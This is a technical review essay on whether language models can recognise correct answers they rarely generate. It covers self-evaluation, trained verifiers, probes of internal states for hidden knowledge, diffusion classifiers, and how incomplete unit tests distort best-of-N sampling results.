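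| Model size (parameters) | Acceptable sentences (%) | Correct verdicts (%) | Best score from always giving the same verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 million | 27 | 42 | 73 |
| 3 billion | 39 | 54 | 61 |
| 11 billion | 60 | 66 | 60 |

The last column is calculated from the first column of results. If only 27 per cent of the sentences are acceptable, someone who rejects all of them is right 73 per cent of the time. The smallest model did worse than that, and worse than a coin flip. Only the largest model did better than always giving the same verdict. Comparing the two middle columns therefore doesn't show that judging is easier, because a useless judge could score higher than a poor writer. Pang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and note that the quality of the sentences affects how accurate the verdicts are.

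Their other tests are better evidence that the verdicts carry some information. When a model chose the best of three summaries, its choice was closer to a reference summary than the average of the three, on all three measures. In another test, the model answered a reasoning question again if it judged its first answer wrong. Accuracy improved or stayed about the same on 10 of 12 tasks. It rose from 50.7 to 57.2 per cent on three-object logic puzzles, but fell from 13.7 to 10.6 per cent on a task about tracking five shuffled objects. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a model on verdicts from a frozen copy of the original model, without an answer key. Accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose from 31.2 to 37.1 per cent.

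### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things.

| Study | What the model judges | What counts as judging well |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | A right answer among prepared wrong ones | Matching people who write equally well |
| Jiang and colleagues | Several of its own answers | Beating a random pick from those answers |
| Pang and colleagues | One of its own sentences | Giving correct verdicts more often than writing acceptable sentences |

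The same model could pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a model that picks slightly better answers than a random draw passes the second test but fails the first if a person would pick much better ones.

The models differ too. Pang and colleagues used FLAN-T5, and the FLAN family was the exception in Jiang and colleagues' study. Flan-T5-XXL, which both studies tested, gained 5.8 points on TriviaQA and 6 on TruthfulQA from choosing among its answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the reason may be pre-training, in which these models filled in missing pieces of text instead of always predicting the next token. But the FLAN models also had different training data, and the researchers warn against drawing a firm conclusion.

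The result also depends on the wrong options. Jiang and colleagues repeated their test with easier ones. On TriviaQA they replaced the model's wrong answers with right answers to other questions, and on GSM8K they multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100. The gap became large and positive on TriviaQA and improved for every model tested on GSM8K. This fits the explanation suggested earlier for Davidson and colleagues' results, that a model is worse at rejecting its own mistakes than wrong answers from another source.

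A selector in best-of-N sampling has to choose among the model's own answers, so only the test on those answers measures the relevant ability. But Jiang and colleagues asked the model to state its choice, which may leave out some of the information in its probabilities.

### P(True)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced P(True), a score based on the model's probabilities instead of its stated verdict. The model first proposes an answer. The researchers then show it the question and the answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability it gives to "True".

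Like the model's own score in the example of the glasses, P(True) can rank answers correctly even when every stated verdict is the same. A simple formula shows how. Suppose that a model's log-odds of saying "True" are the sum of two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{True})}{1-P(\text{True})} = e(x,y) + b$$

Here $e(x,y)$ reflects the evidence for answer $y$ to question $x$, and $b$ is a general tendency to agree. If the evidence is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $b$ is 2, then P(True) is 0.95 for the right answer and 0.73 for the wrong one. The model judges both answers "True", but adding the same $b$ to every answer doesn't change their order, so best-of-N still picks the right one.

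Ratings in words or whole numbers lose information in a similar way. Pang and colleagues asked models to rate some texts from 1 to 10. If a model gives two summaries an 8, the tie has to be broken at random. But the model may have assigned a higher probability to a 9 for one summary than for the other. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, would recover that difference.

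The Anthropic paper reports that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format. When a model is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are right. This helps in deciding when to trust the model. But good calibration, like a high pooled AUROC, can come from recognising hard questions, so it doesn't guarantee a gain from selection.

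Self-evaluation improved further when the model saw many of its own samples before judging one of them. Some of that improvement may come from the model favouring the most common answer, since the samples show how often each answer occurs. Comparing answers could also help by cancelling the tendency to agree, because $b$ drops out when one answer's log-odds are subtracted from another's. *GenSelect* (2025) cites work on mathematics in which leading models could be weak at checking single solutions but were better at finding errors when they compared solutions. But Jiang and colleagues found little difference between scoring each answer separately and choosing among them all at once.

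### Training a model to check, and letting it reason first

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, tested how much training and reasoning improve such judgements. They fine-tuned Gemma, a family of small open models from Google, to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This simple version did about as well as, or slightly better than, an ordinary verifier that outputs only a number.

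A second version of the verifier wrote out a check of the solution before giving its verdict. The researchers sampled 32 checks for each solution and averaged the probability of "Yes", so that one faulty check would affect the score less. In one problem, two streaming services cost 10 dollars each, with 20 per cent off for buying both. The solution used 10 dollars as the price of the pair, so its answer was 8 dollars instead of 16. The ordinary verifier scored this solution at 0.999, while the verifier that reasoned first scored it at 0.0015.

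The table shows results on the mathematics sections of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The verifiers had trained only on school mathematics, and each chose from 32 solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, a larger Google model.

| Subject | One sample (%) | Ordinary verifier (%) | Verifier that reasons first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
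| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The ordinary verifier produced most of the gain, and reasoning added 0.5 to 3.5 points. Reasoning mattered much more on two word-manipulation tasks, sorting words and joining their last letters, where best-of-N with the reasoning verifier raised average accuracy from 5 to 45.3 per cent. Using the right answers to select did only slightly better.

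These gains don't show that the generators could already recognise which of their answers were right. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 73 to 93.4 per cent, but Gemini wrote the solutions and a trained Gemma model chose among them. When Gemini judged its own solutions without any training, it did worse than the much smaller Gemma verifiers, even with 32 written checks per solution. On the word tasks, Gemma-2B both wrote and judged the answers, but the verifier had been trained on correct checks written by a program. It may have learned to solve the task and compare its result with the proposed answer. The checks of mathematics problems similarly work out an "expected answer" for each step.

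The abilities to check and produce solutions sometimes overlap. Zhang and colleagues found that adding correct solutions to a verifier's training improved its judgements, although adding too many made them worse. Adding written checks to a generator's training also increased the share of problems it solved in at least one sample. A verifier that reasons before judging may help because it gets a second attempt at the problem and can see a proposed solution.

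### Recognising a bad question and answering it anyway

A model can also start answering a question without using its ability to judge whether the question is sound. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) collected more than 15,000 faulty science questions from about 100 students for *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*. One question gives a classifier 95 per cent accuracy, 90 per cent precision and 85 per cent recall on balanced data, and asks for its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. These figures can't all be right, because that precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 88 per cent. GPT-4 calculated the F1 score when asked for it, but noticed the contradiction when asked whether the question had a problem.

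The researchers tested four models on 1,000 questions that two annotators had independently judged unsolvable. The table gives the share of questions in which each model recognised a fault.

| Model | Question alone (%) | With a hint that it may have issues (%) | Asked whether it has an issue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |
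| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |

Ahn and colleagues call the difference between the first and last columns a "know-act gap". But the last column is weak evidence of knowledge, because every test question was faulty and a model that answered "Yes" to everything would score 100 per cent. To tell whether the models can distinguish faulty questions from good ones, we would also need to know how often they find fault with good ones.

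The models' explanations help to fill this gap. The researchers read 646 pairs of GPT-4 replies to faulty questions. In each pair, GPT-4 answered the question in one reply and, when asked, found a fault with it in the other. In about 35 per cent of the pairs, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. One question described a deck of cards with 543 clubs. GPT-4 did the calculation, but when asked, it pointed out that a standard deck has 13 clubs, which shows real knowledge of the fault. In about 25 per cent of the pairs, GPT-4 answered only a part of the question that made sense.

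Ignoring a fault in a question is sometimes sensible. One question includes a passing claim that quenching and tempering, two ways of treating metal, are the same, but is mainly about the role of enthalpy in metalworking. Many readers would want an answer about enthalpy, ideally with a correction of the claim. To pass the test, however, a model had to recognise the fault and not give a substantive answer that ignored it.

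Ahn and colleagues attribute the gap to next-token generation, in which a model begins an answer without first deciding whether to answer. They trained Qwen2.5-72B on its own replies to the plain question and to the request for faults, with a marker at the start of each reply showing which kind it was. When the model was asked the plain question, its recognition of faults rose from 10.8 to 67.8 per cent, while its accuracy on the GPQA science questions stayed at about 34 per cent. No stronger model supplied the training replies, so Qwen must already have had much of what it needed. But all the training questions came from the same collection of faulty questions, and the model may have learned to recognise that kind of question.

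Three other papers from 2026 suggest that the gap takes several forms. In *CausalT5k* (2026), which tests reasoning about cause and effect, five models named the flaw in an argument in 77 to 91 per cent of cases, but in about half of all cases their final answer didn't reflect it. Llama 3.3 70B named the flaw in 91.2 per cent of cases, but both named it and answered appropriately in only 41.7 per cent. These models had already stated what was wrong, so a failure to check can't explain their answers.

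*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) found that a model checking its work may detect missing information but not invented information. One problem asked for a total in dollars without giving a price, and the model answered that the total could not be determined. When the prompt added a price of 3 dollars that was not in the problem, the model used it and answered 42. Accepting a figure from the user is often reasonable, but on some reading questions models also claimed that the passage itself contained the invented fact.

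*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models call a tool, such as a search function, when they judge that they need one. It measured how much more often a model judged correctly but acted wrongly than judged wrongly but acted correctly. For the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, this difference was 42.6 points in the version without a reasoning stage and 2.0 points in the version with one. Every task in this part of the test required a tool, so always answering "Yes" would again have counted as good judgement. Still, the smaller difference suggests that a model is much more likely to follow its own judgement if it reasons before acting.

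### Predicting what a model can learn to write

If a model's judgements can reveal abilities that its own writing does not yet show, they should help predict how well it will write after further training. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 16 base models with between 4 billion and a trillion parameters. Base models often answer open-ended requests badly.

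The researchers gave base models 28,683 pairs of responses to medical, legal, financial, creative-writing and complex instruction-following tasks. One response in each pair met every item on a checklist, while the other failed between one and five items but was about the same length. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the responses and GPT-4.1 checked them. In a sample of 100 pairs, human reviewers agreed with the labels 92 per cent of the time. Each base model's score was the share of pairs in which it preferred the better response.

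Across the models, this score correlated above 0.9 with how well their instruction-trained versions wrote. Standard knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with later performance on medical questions, so the result probably isn't just that good models do well on every test. Size and general quality could still explain much of the correlation, because larger models tended to be better at both judging and writing.

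A small training experiment gives some further support. Li, Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three of the models on medical questions. The models' final results ranked in the same order as their judgement scores, with Qwen3-4B ahead of the larger but older Qwen2.5-7B. But with only three models, a random guess would get the order right one time in six.

Some of the scores also suggest that the test measures more than judgement. Qwen2.5-7B picked the better response in only 41 per cent of the easiest pairs, where guessing would give 50. With thousands of pairs, chance doesn't explain the gap. The model may have preferred the flawed responses, or it may have been poor at choosing between options labelled A and B. If the second explanation is right, the score partly measures how well a base model follows instructions, an ability that would also help to predict its later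 performance.

The correlation is compatible with the Generative AI Paradox, because models that judge better can also write better even if they all judge worse than people who write equally well.

### Images

It is easier to tell which model is judging the outputs in image generation, because the selector is often a separate model. OpenAI's first DALL-E (2021) generated many images for a caption, and CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with captions, ranked them. If ranking yields a better image, this shows that DALL-E could produce it, but it was CLIP that recognised it as better.

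West and colleagues also used separate models. Midjourney generated the images, and CLIP and a related model, OpenCLIP, tried to pick the one that matched a caption. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 100 to about 69 per cent when the wrong images were harder to rule out, while people did well in both cases. The experiment did not test what Midjourney could recognise. Midjourney's success at generating was lower than CLIP's at selecting. The researchers still counted the results as support for the paradox because they assumed that an average person could not make images of that quality.

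With a diffusion model, the generator itself can do the judging. Such a model learns to remove random noise from images, guided by a caption. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) used this to classify images without further training. The method adds noise $\epsilon$ to an image, has the model predict that noise under each possible caption $c$, and picks the caption with the smallest average error:

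$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_c \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\right\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the image with an amount of noise set by $t$, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction. The error is a proxy for how improbable the image is under the model, given the caption. With this method, Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, beat the strongest CLIP-style models on Winoground, which tests whether a model can match images to captions that use the same words in a different order.

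This is good evidence that the generator's probabilities contain information about how objects relate. But the test compares captions for one image, while best-of-N compares images for one caption. A plain image may be easy to denoise with any caption, so choosing the image with the smallest error could favour simple pictures, much as total probability favours short answers in text. A fairer score would measure how much the caption reduces the error for each image.

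*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) tested diffusion models on Self-Bench, a set of images made by diffusion models. When a diffusion model fails on photographs, it may be because they look unlike its own images, and Self-Bench reduces that difference. The paper concludes that diffusion classifiers understand compositionality, but only under certain conditions.

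## Reading knowledge from internal states when sampling fails

Best-of-N sampling can miss knowledge when a model can recognise the right answer but almost never writes it, as with the invented facts in Davidson and colleagues' study. To look for such knowledge, researchers use the model's internal states to score candidate answers, and add the right answer to the candidates if necessary.

### Choosing among thirty answers with a probe

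In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer was right. The probes worked best at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on trivia questions, a probe at those tokens reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on output probabilities.

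These figures pool the answers to many questions, so they partly reflect which questions are hard. A probe that read only the end of the question, before the model had written anything, reached 0.76. Orgad and colleagues therefore used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. Accuracy rose on all three tasks they tried, and by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions, including those where the model usually gave one particular wrong answer but gave the right one at least once.

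Part of that large gain comes from how they grouped the questions. When a single wrong answer makes up most of the samples, a majority vote fails by definition, and even a random pick would do better. The probes also rarely outperformed the output probabilities on a new dataset. Orgad and colleagues take this as a sign that models represent truth differently for different skills, but the probes may simply have learned regularities of one dataset.

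### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave a formal definition of knowledge that a model has but does not express. Take a question $q$, a set $A$ of right answers, a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones, and a score $S$ computed from the model. The measure $K$ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right]$$

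The set $A$ includes different wordings of the same answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City". If $K$ is 1, every right answer outranks every wrong one, which the researchers call perfect knowledge. The full definition also averages over different ways of asking the question, but the experiments used only one wording per question. $K$ is the same as AUROC within a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure instead of half a success.

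An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. The study tested three: the probability of the whole answer, that probability corrected for length, and P(True). An internal score can also use the model's intermediate computations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by a statistically significant margin. No study can try every external score, and a better one might shrink the gap. Gekhman and colleagues call their results a lower bound because a better internal score might widen the gap.

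### The experiment

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each, asking who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which record label represents a musician. For each question they took the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1. If the reference answer was not among them, which happened for 64 per cent of questions, they added it by hand. A separate language model marked every answer as right or wrong. After checking 1,080 of its marks, the researchers estimated that 91 to 100 per cent of the answers it accepted were right, depending on the type of question.

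The internal score came from a linear probe like the one Li and colleagues used to select programs. It took the model's hidden state for a question and a proposed answer as input. The researchers trained it on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding, each paired with that correct answer and a wrong one sampled at a temperature of 2. They chose questions the model probably knew so that the probe would learn to distinguish between answers to the same question. A probe trained on ordinary successes and failures might learn only to detect whether the model knows the subject.

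The probe gave a higher average $K$ than every external score for all three models and all four types of question. The average relative gap over the best external score was 40 per cent, equivalent to a rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 14 per cent for Llama, 48 for Mistral and 57 for Gemma. P(True) was the best external score throughout and the reason for Llama's small gap. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the much larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 12.5 per cent, so greater size did not clearly remove the gap.

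### The Volvo B58

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table gives Gemma's scores for six answers.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
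| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | **0.375** | **0.625** | **1** |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. When answers are ranked by the probability of writing them, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so $K$ is 3/8. P(True) ranks five pairs correctly and ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group". The probe ranks all eight correctly, although it scores "Volvo" only slightly above "BMW Group".

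The probe also scores every answer below one half, so the useful information is in the ranking, as it was for the eight answers about the price of glasses.

Gemma generated "Volvo" in some of its 1,000 samples but never "Volvo Buses". Best-of-N with the probe would still return a correct answer, because the probe ranks "Volvo" above everything else Gemma generated.

### What selection gains, and what it misses

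The table shows how often each way of choosing among the 1,000 samples gave a right answer. For the last row, the researchers added the reference answer to the candidates whenever the model had not written it.

| Method | Llama (%) | Mistral (%) | Gemma (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
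| Most probable answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Answer key | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |
| Probe, with the missing answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |

Selecting answers with the probe scored 10.4 points higher than picking a random sample, but only 2.5 points higher than greedy decoding and 1.4 higher than choosing the most probable answer. Selecting with an answer key beat greedy decoding by 23.1 points. When the samples included a right answer, the probe still chose a wrong one nearly half the time, although the model may have guessed some of those right answers. The comparison leaves out P(True), so it doesn't show whether selecting by the model's own verdicts would have worked less well than using the probe.

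Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ but gained least from selection. This can happen because $K$ counts every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one, while best-of-N depends only on the top-ranked answer. Suppose each question has one right answer and 100 wrong ones. If five wrong answers always outrank the right one, $K$ is 0.95 but selection always fails. If the right answer ranks first on 95 per cent of questions and last on the rest, $K$ is also 0.95, but selection succeeds on 95 per cent of questions.

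Adding the missing answer raised the probe's average accuracy from 23.7 to 32.0 per cent. The models couldn't achieve this score alone, because the extra candidate came from the answer key. The score's upper limit is 100 per cent rather than 44.3, because a perfect selector could now find a right answer among every question's candidates.

### Right answers that never appeared

For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not written that answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2 per cent under a stricter test, which required that no correct answer in any wording had appeared, that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01, and that the probe ranked the candidates perfectly.

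The models wrote no right answer for 56 per cent of the questions, so the stricter figure is about one in eight of those questions. That is far more than chance would produce, since a random ranking with 100 different wrong answers would put the added answer first only about 1 per cent of the time.

For these questions, best-of-N would return a wrong answer even with a perfect selector, and a researcher looking only at the samples might conclude that the model did not know the fact. A thousand wrong samples put an upper bound on how often the model writes a right answer, but they don't show whether it could recognise one.

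Recognising an answer is much easier than recalling it. Gekhman and colleagues compare the models to people with a word on the tip of their tongue. Naming one person among the world's 8.2 billion takes about 33 bits of information, but picking the right name out of 101 candidates takes fewer than 7. Adding the correct answer to the candidates supplies the remaining information. The result is therefore good evidence that the model's states contain some information about the fact, but weaker evidence that they contain enough to produce the name.

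### Could the probe supply the knowledge itself?

A probe learns from labelled answers, so its score might reflect those labels rather than knowledge encoded in the model. If the probe's training set included the fact that Volvo Buses makes the B58, the probe could memorise it.

Gekhman and colleagues report that the people, products and companies in the training questions did not overlap with those in the test questions, but the filters described in their appendix are narrower. They removed repeated questions. Where the subject and answer were of the same type, as with marriages, they also prevented a subject in one set from being an answer in the other. A large manufacturer might therefore still be the right answer to questions in both sets.

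They also trained classifiers on the text of the questions and answers, using either word counts or the average of Qwen3-32B's input embeddings, which represent each token before the model has processed it. On a test with one right and one wrong answer per question, these classifiers scored between 49 and 51 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The probe on Qwen's hidden states scored 64 per cent. All of them fitted their training examples almost perfectly, but memorising those examples didn't help with new questions. This is strong evidence that the probe was not relying on facts it had learned in training.

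The probe could still have learned what a right answer tends to look like. The right answers in its training set matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling. The reference answers added in the test also used the database's wording, so a probe that favoured standard names would rank them too highly. Word counts might not reveal such a preference. One could check for it by adding another question's reference answer to the candidates, since that answer would have the same kind of wording but be wrong.

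Simple cues can identify correct answers about as well as a probe does. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among four sampled answers to each of 39 questions, where the four included both right and wrong answers. It chose correctly 34 times, compared with 23 expected from random choice. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, chose correctly 35 times. The answers in *Inside-Out* were short names, which give fewer such clues, but the paper did not report a surface-feature baseline.

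A probe could also learn to compute the answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could recover the right result of a sum with more than 90 per cent accuracy, even when the model gave a wrong one, but only in the deeper layers. Probes that had learned to do the sums from the numbers in the question should have succeeded in earlier layers too, so the paper concludes that the probes probably refined partial information about the result.

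Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's own states predict its success better than another model's states do. Their probes used states computed from the question alone. Probes on another model did about as well, partly because two models were both right or both wrong on about 75 to 80 per cent of questions. On questions where only one of the two was right, the model's own states had an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for mathematics. This suggests that a model's states contain some information about its own recall of facts. Because the probes were not given proposed answers, they could not test whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

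### Is the knowledge hidden from the output?

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. They asked models whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. Half did, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by one change in meaning. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" every time, but the difference between its logits for "YES" and "NO" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for an internal probe.

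The main problem was the threshold. "YES" always had the higher logit, but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. Moving the threshold to a value chosen on other problems raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the logits.

The probe also relied partly on whether a conclusion sounded plausible, since a probe still reached 0.817 with the premises removed. When the invalid conclusions only swapped the roles of the people or things involved, the probe without the premises fell to 0.592, while a probe with them reached 0.915, so the model must have used the premises on those problems.

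A misplaced threshold can explain why a model's stated verdict is worse than a probe, but not the gap in *Inside-Out*. *Inside-Out* calculated P(True) by comparing the model's probabilities for two verdicts, which ranks answers in the same order as the difference between the verdicts' logits. $K$ depends only on that ranking, so moving the threshold would not change it. The studies may differ because Villuri and colleagues gave the models everything they needed in the prompt, whereas the questions in *Inside-Out* required facts from training. The logic tests were also synthetic, so they don't establish how much knowledge is hidden in ordinary use.

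### Information that the model does not use

Even if a probe reads genuine information, the model may not use it when it answers. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The same hidden states contained both signals, and the two signals often disagreed.

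To find out which information affects an answer, researchers have to change the model's internal states and check whether the answer changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this with Gemma-2-9B and a probe for true and false statements. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's output up to 27 per cent of the time. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed it 6 per cent of the time, and removing random features, 1 per cent. A probe can therefore be accurate while relying largely on features that have little effect on the output.

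In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe on Minerva-7B distinguished true from false premises with 77 per cent accuracy. On 25 prompts where the model gave a false answer instead of the true one, removing the direction the probe used never restored the true answer, while removing the direction associated with the false answer restored it on 11. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that pushing a model's states along a truth direction made right answers more probable relative to wrong ones when the model already favoured the right answer, but had little effect when it favoured a wrong one.

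These experiments do not show that the information is absent, since another intervention might work. But if only an outside classifier can turn a model's states into a right answer, the ability belongs to the model and the classifier together, and it remains uncertain whether the model could ever identify the answer alone.

### Recovering facts without a probe

Models can produce some answers that ordinary sampling misses if they reason first. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with reasoning on or off. Most questions asked for a single fact, so there was little to work out. Reasoning still raised coverage at up to 100 samples for every model and benchmark, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

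Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Compared with answering without reasoning, this raised single-sample accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one benchmark and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. Writing the phrase only once helped less. The model also recovered most of the gain in coverage with reasoning turned off when it received a short list of facts from its own reasoning, without any statement that gave away the answer. A failure to find an answer in many samples may therefore reflect how the researchers asked for it.

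Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for inaccessible facts using only what models write, so no trained classifier could have supplied the knowledge. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if, given the text that came before it, the model could complete the statement or answer a question about it in more than half of its attempts. They counted the model as knowing the fact only if it passed four separate questions without that text, two asking for the fact in its original direction and two in reverse.

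GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts that a model could not recall directly. Models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to write the answer, but not when they chose it from a list. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through internal states.

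Part of their gap comes from the definitions, because a model needs to pass only one of two tests for encoding but all four for knowledge. If it passed each test independently 95 per cent of the time, it would appear to encode 99.8 per cent of facts and know 81 per cent. A model may also infer a fact it never stored from the preceding text, although the researchers tried to choose facts that the text would not reveal. *LUMOS* (2026) criticises studies of model knowledge for rarely checking what the models saw in training. Davidson and colleagues knew what their models had seen about the invented facts, because they had written the training sentences themselves.

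## When the reward is wrong

All the selectors discussed so far can make mistakes, even answer keys and unit tests. These mistakes matter more as N grows, because each extra sample is another chance for a wrong answer to get a high score.

### How a few false passes distort a result

Suppose 1 per cent of a model's programs are right and pass a set of tests, 5 per cent are wrong but also pass, and 94 per cent fail. The selector returns a random program from those that pass. The chance that at least one of N programs passes is $1-0.94^N$, and a returned program is right one time in six.

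| Samples | A program passes (%) | The returned program is right (%) | At least one sample is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 46.1 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 99.8 | 16.6 | 63.4 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 100.0 |

The faulty test can make the model look better or worse than it is. With 100 samples, a researcher who trusted the test would report 99.8 per cent coverage, when the true figure is 63.4 per cent. A researcher who checked the returned programs by hand would find only 16.6 per cent of them correct, and might conclude that the model rarely writes a correct program, although most batches contained one.

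More generally, let $p$ be the share of samples that are right, $t$ the share of right samples that the test accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong samples that it accepts. As N grows, the accuracy of the returned answer approaches

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

Rejecting some right answers only means the model needs more attempts, as long as the test never accepts a wrong one. If it does accept wrong answers, rejecting right ones also lowers the limit. In the example, a test that rejected half the right programs would lower the limit from 17 to 9 per cent.

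### Programs that pass incomplete tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how often this happens with real programs. The study used the original unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP to select programs, then checked them with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same problems. For most models, it used at least 200 samples per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

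Weaker models had a larger share of false positives, meaning programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. For some models, accuracy among the passing programs was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so they could not match GPT-4o by resampling until the original tests passed, even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests.

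Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well. The formula above would produce a similar trend without any such difference. If every model's wrong programs passed 5 per cent of the time and its correct programs always passed, 99 per cent of the passing programs would be correct for a model with $p = 0.8$, but only 69 per cent for a model with $p = 0.1$.

These results weaken some of the programming evidence in earlier sections. An incorrect program can pass an incomplete set of unit tests without being a guess, even though Yue and colleagues are right that it is nearly impossible to pass a full set by guessing. In one of the false positives that Stroebl and colleagues read, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list. The program also converted decimals to whole numbers, but the original tests missed this error because they contained only whole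 numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. The extended tests may be too strict in places, since some problems don't specify how to handle unusual input.

The share of false positives also rose with the number of attempts, even though each sample is independent of the last. The model solves easy problems within a few attempts, so later successes come mostly from hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. Suppose that half the problems are like the example above, while on the other half 90 per cent of samples are right and 1 per cent are wrong but pass. The share of passing programs that are wrong is then 6 per cent with one attempt and 42 per cent with unlimited attempts.

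More attempts can therefore do harm if wrong programs are penalised. If a right program earns 1 point, a wrong one that passes loses 1 point, and returning nothing scores 0, the average score in this example is 0.43 with one attempt, 0.45 with two, and 0.16 with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern for four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty for a wrong program that passed was four times the value of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computation was free. The right penalty depends on the use, and Stroebl and colleagues don't claim to know it for any real application.

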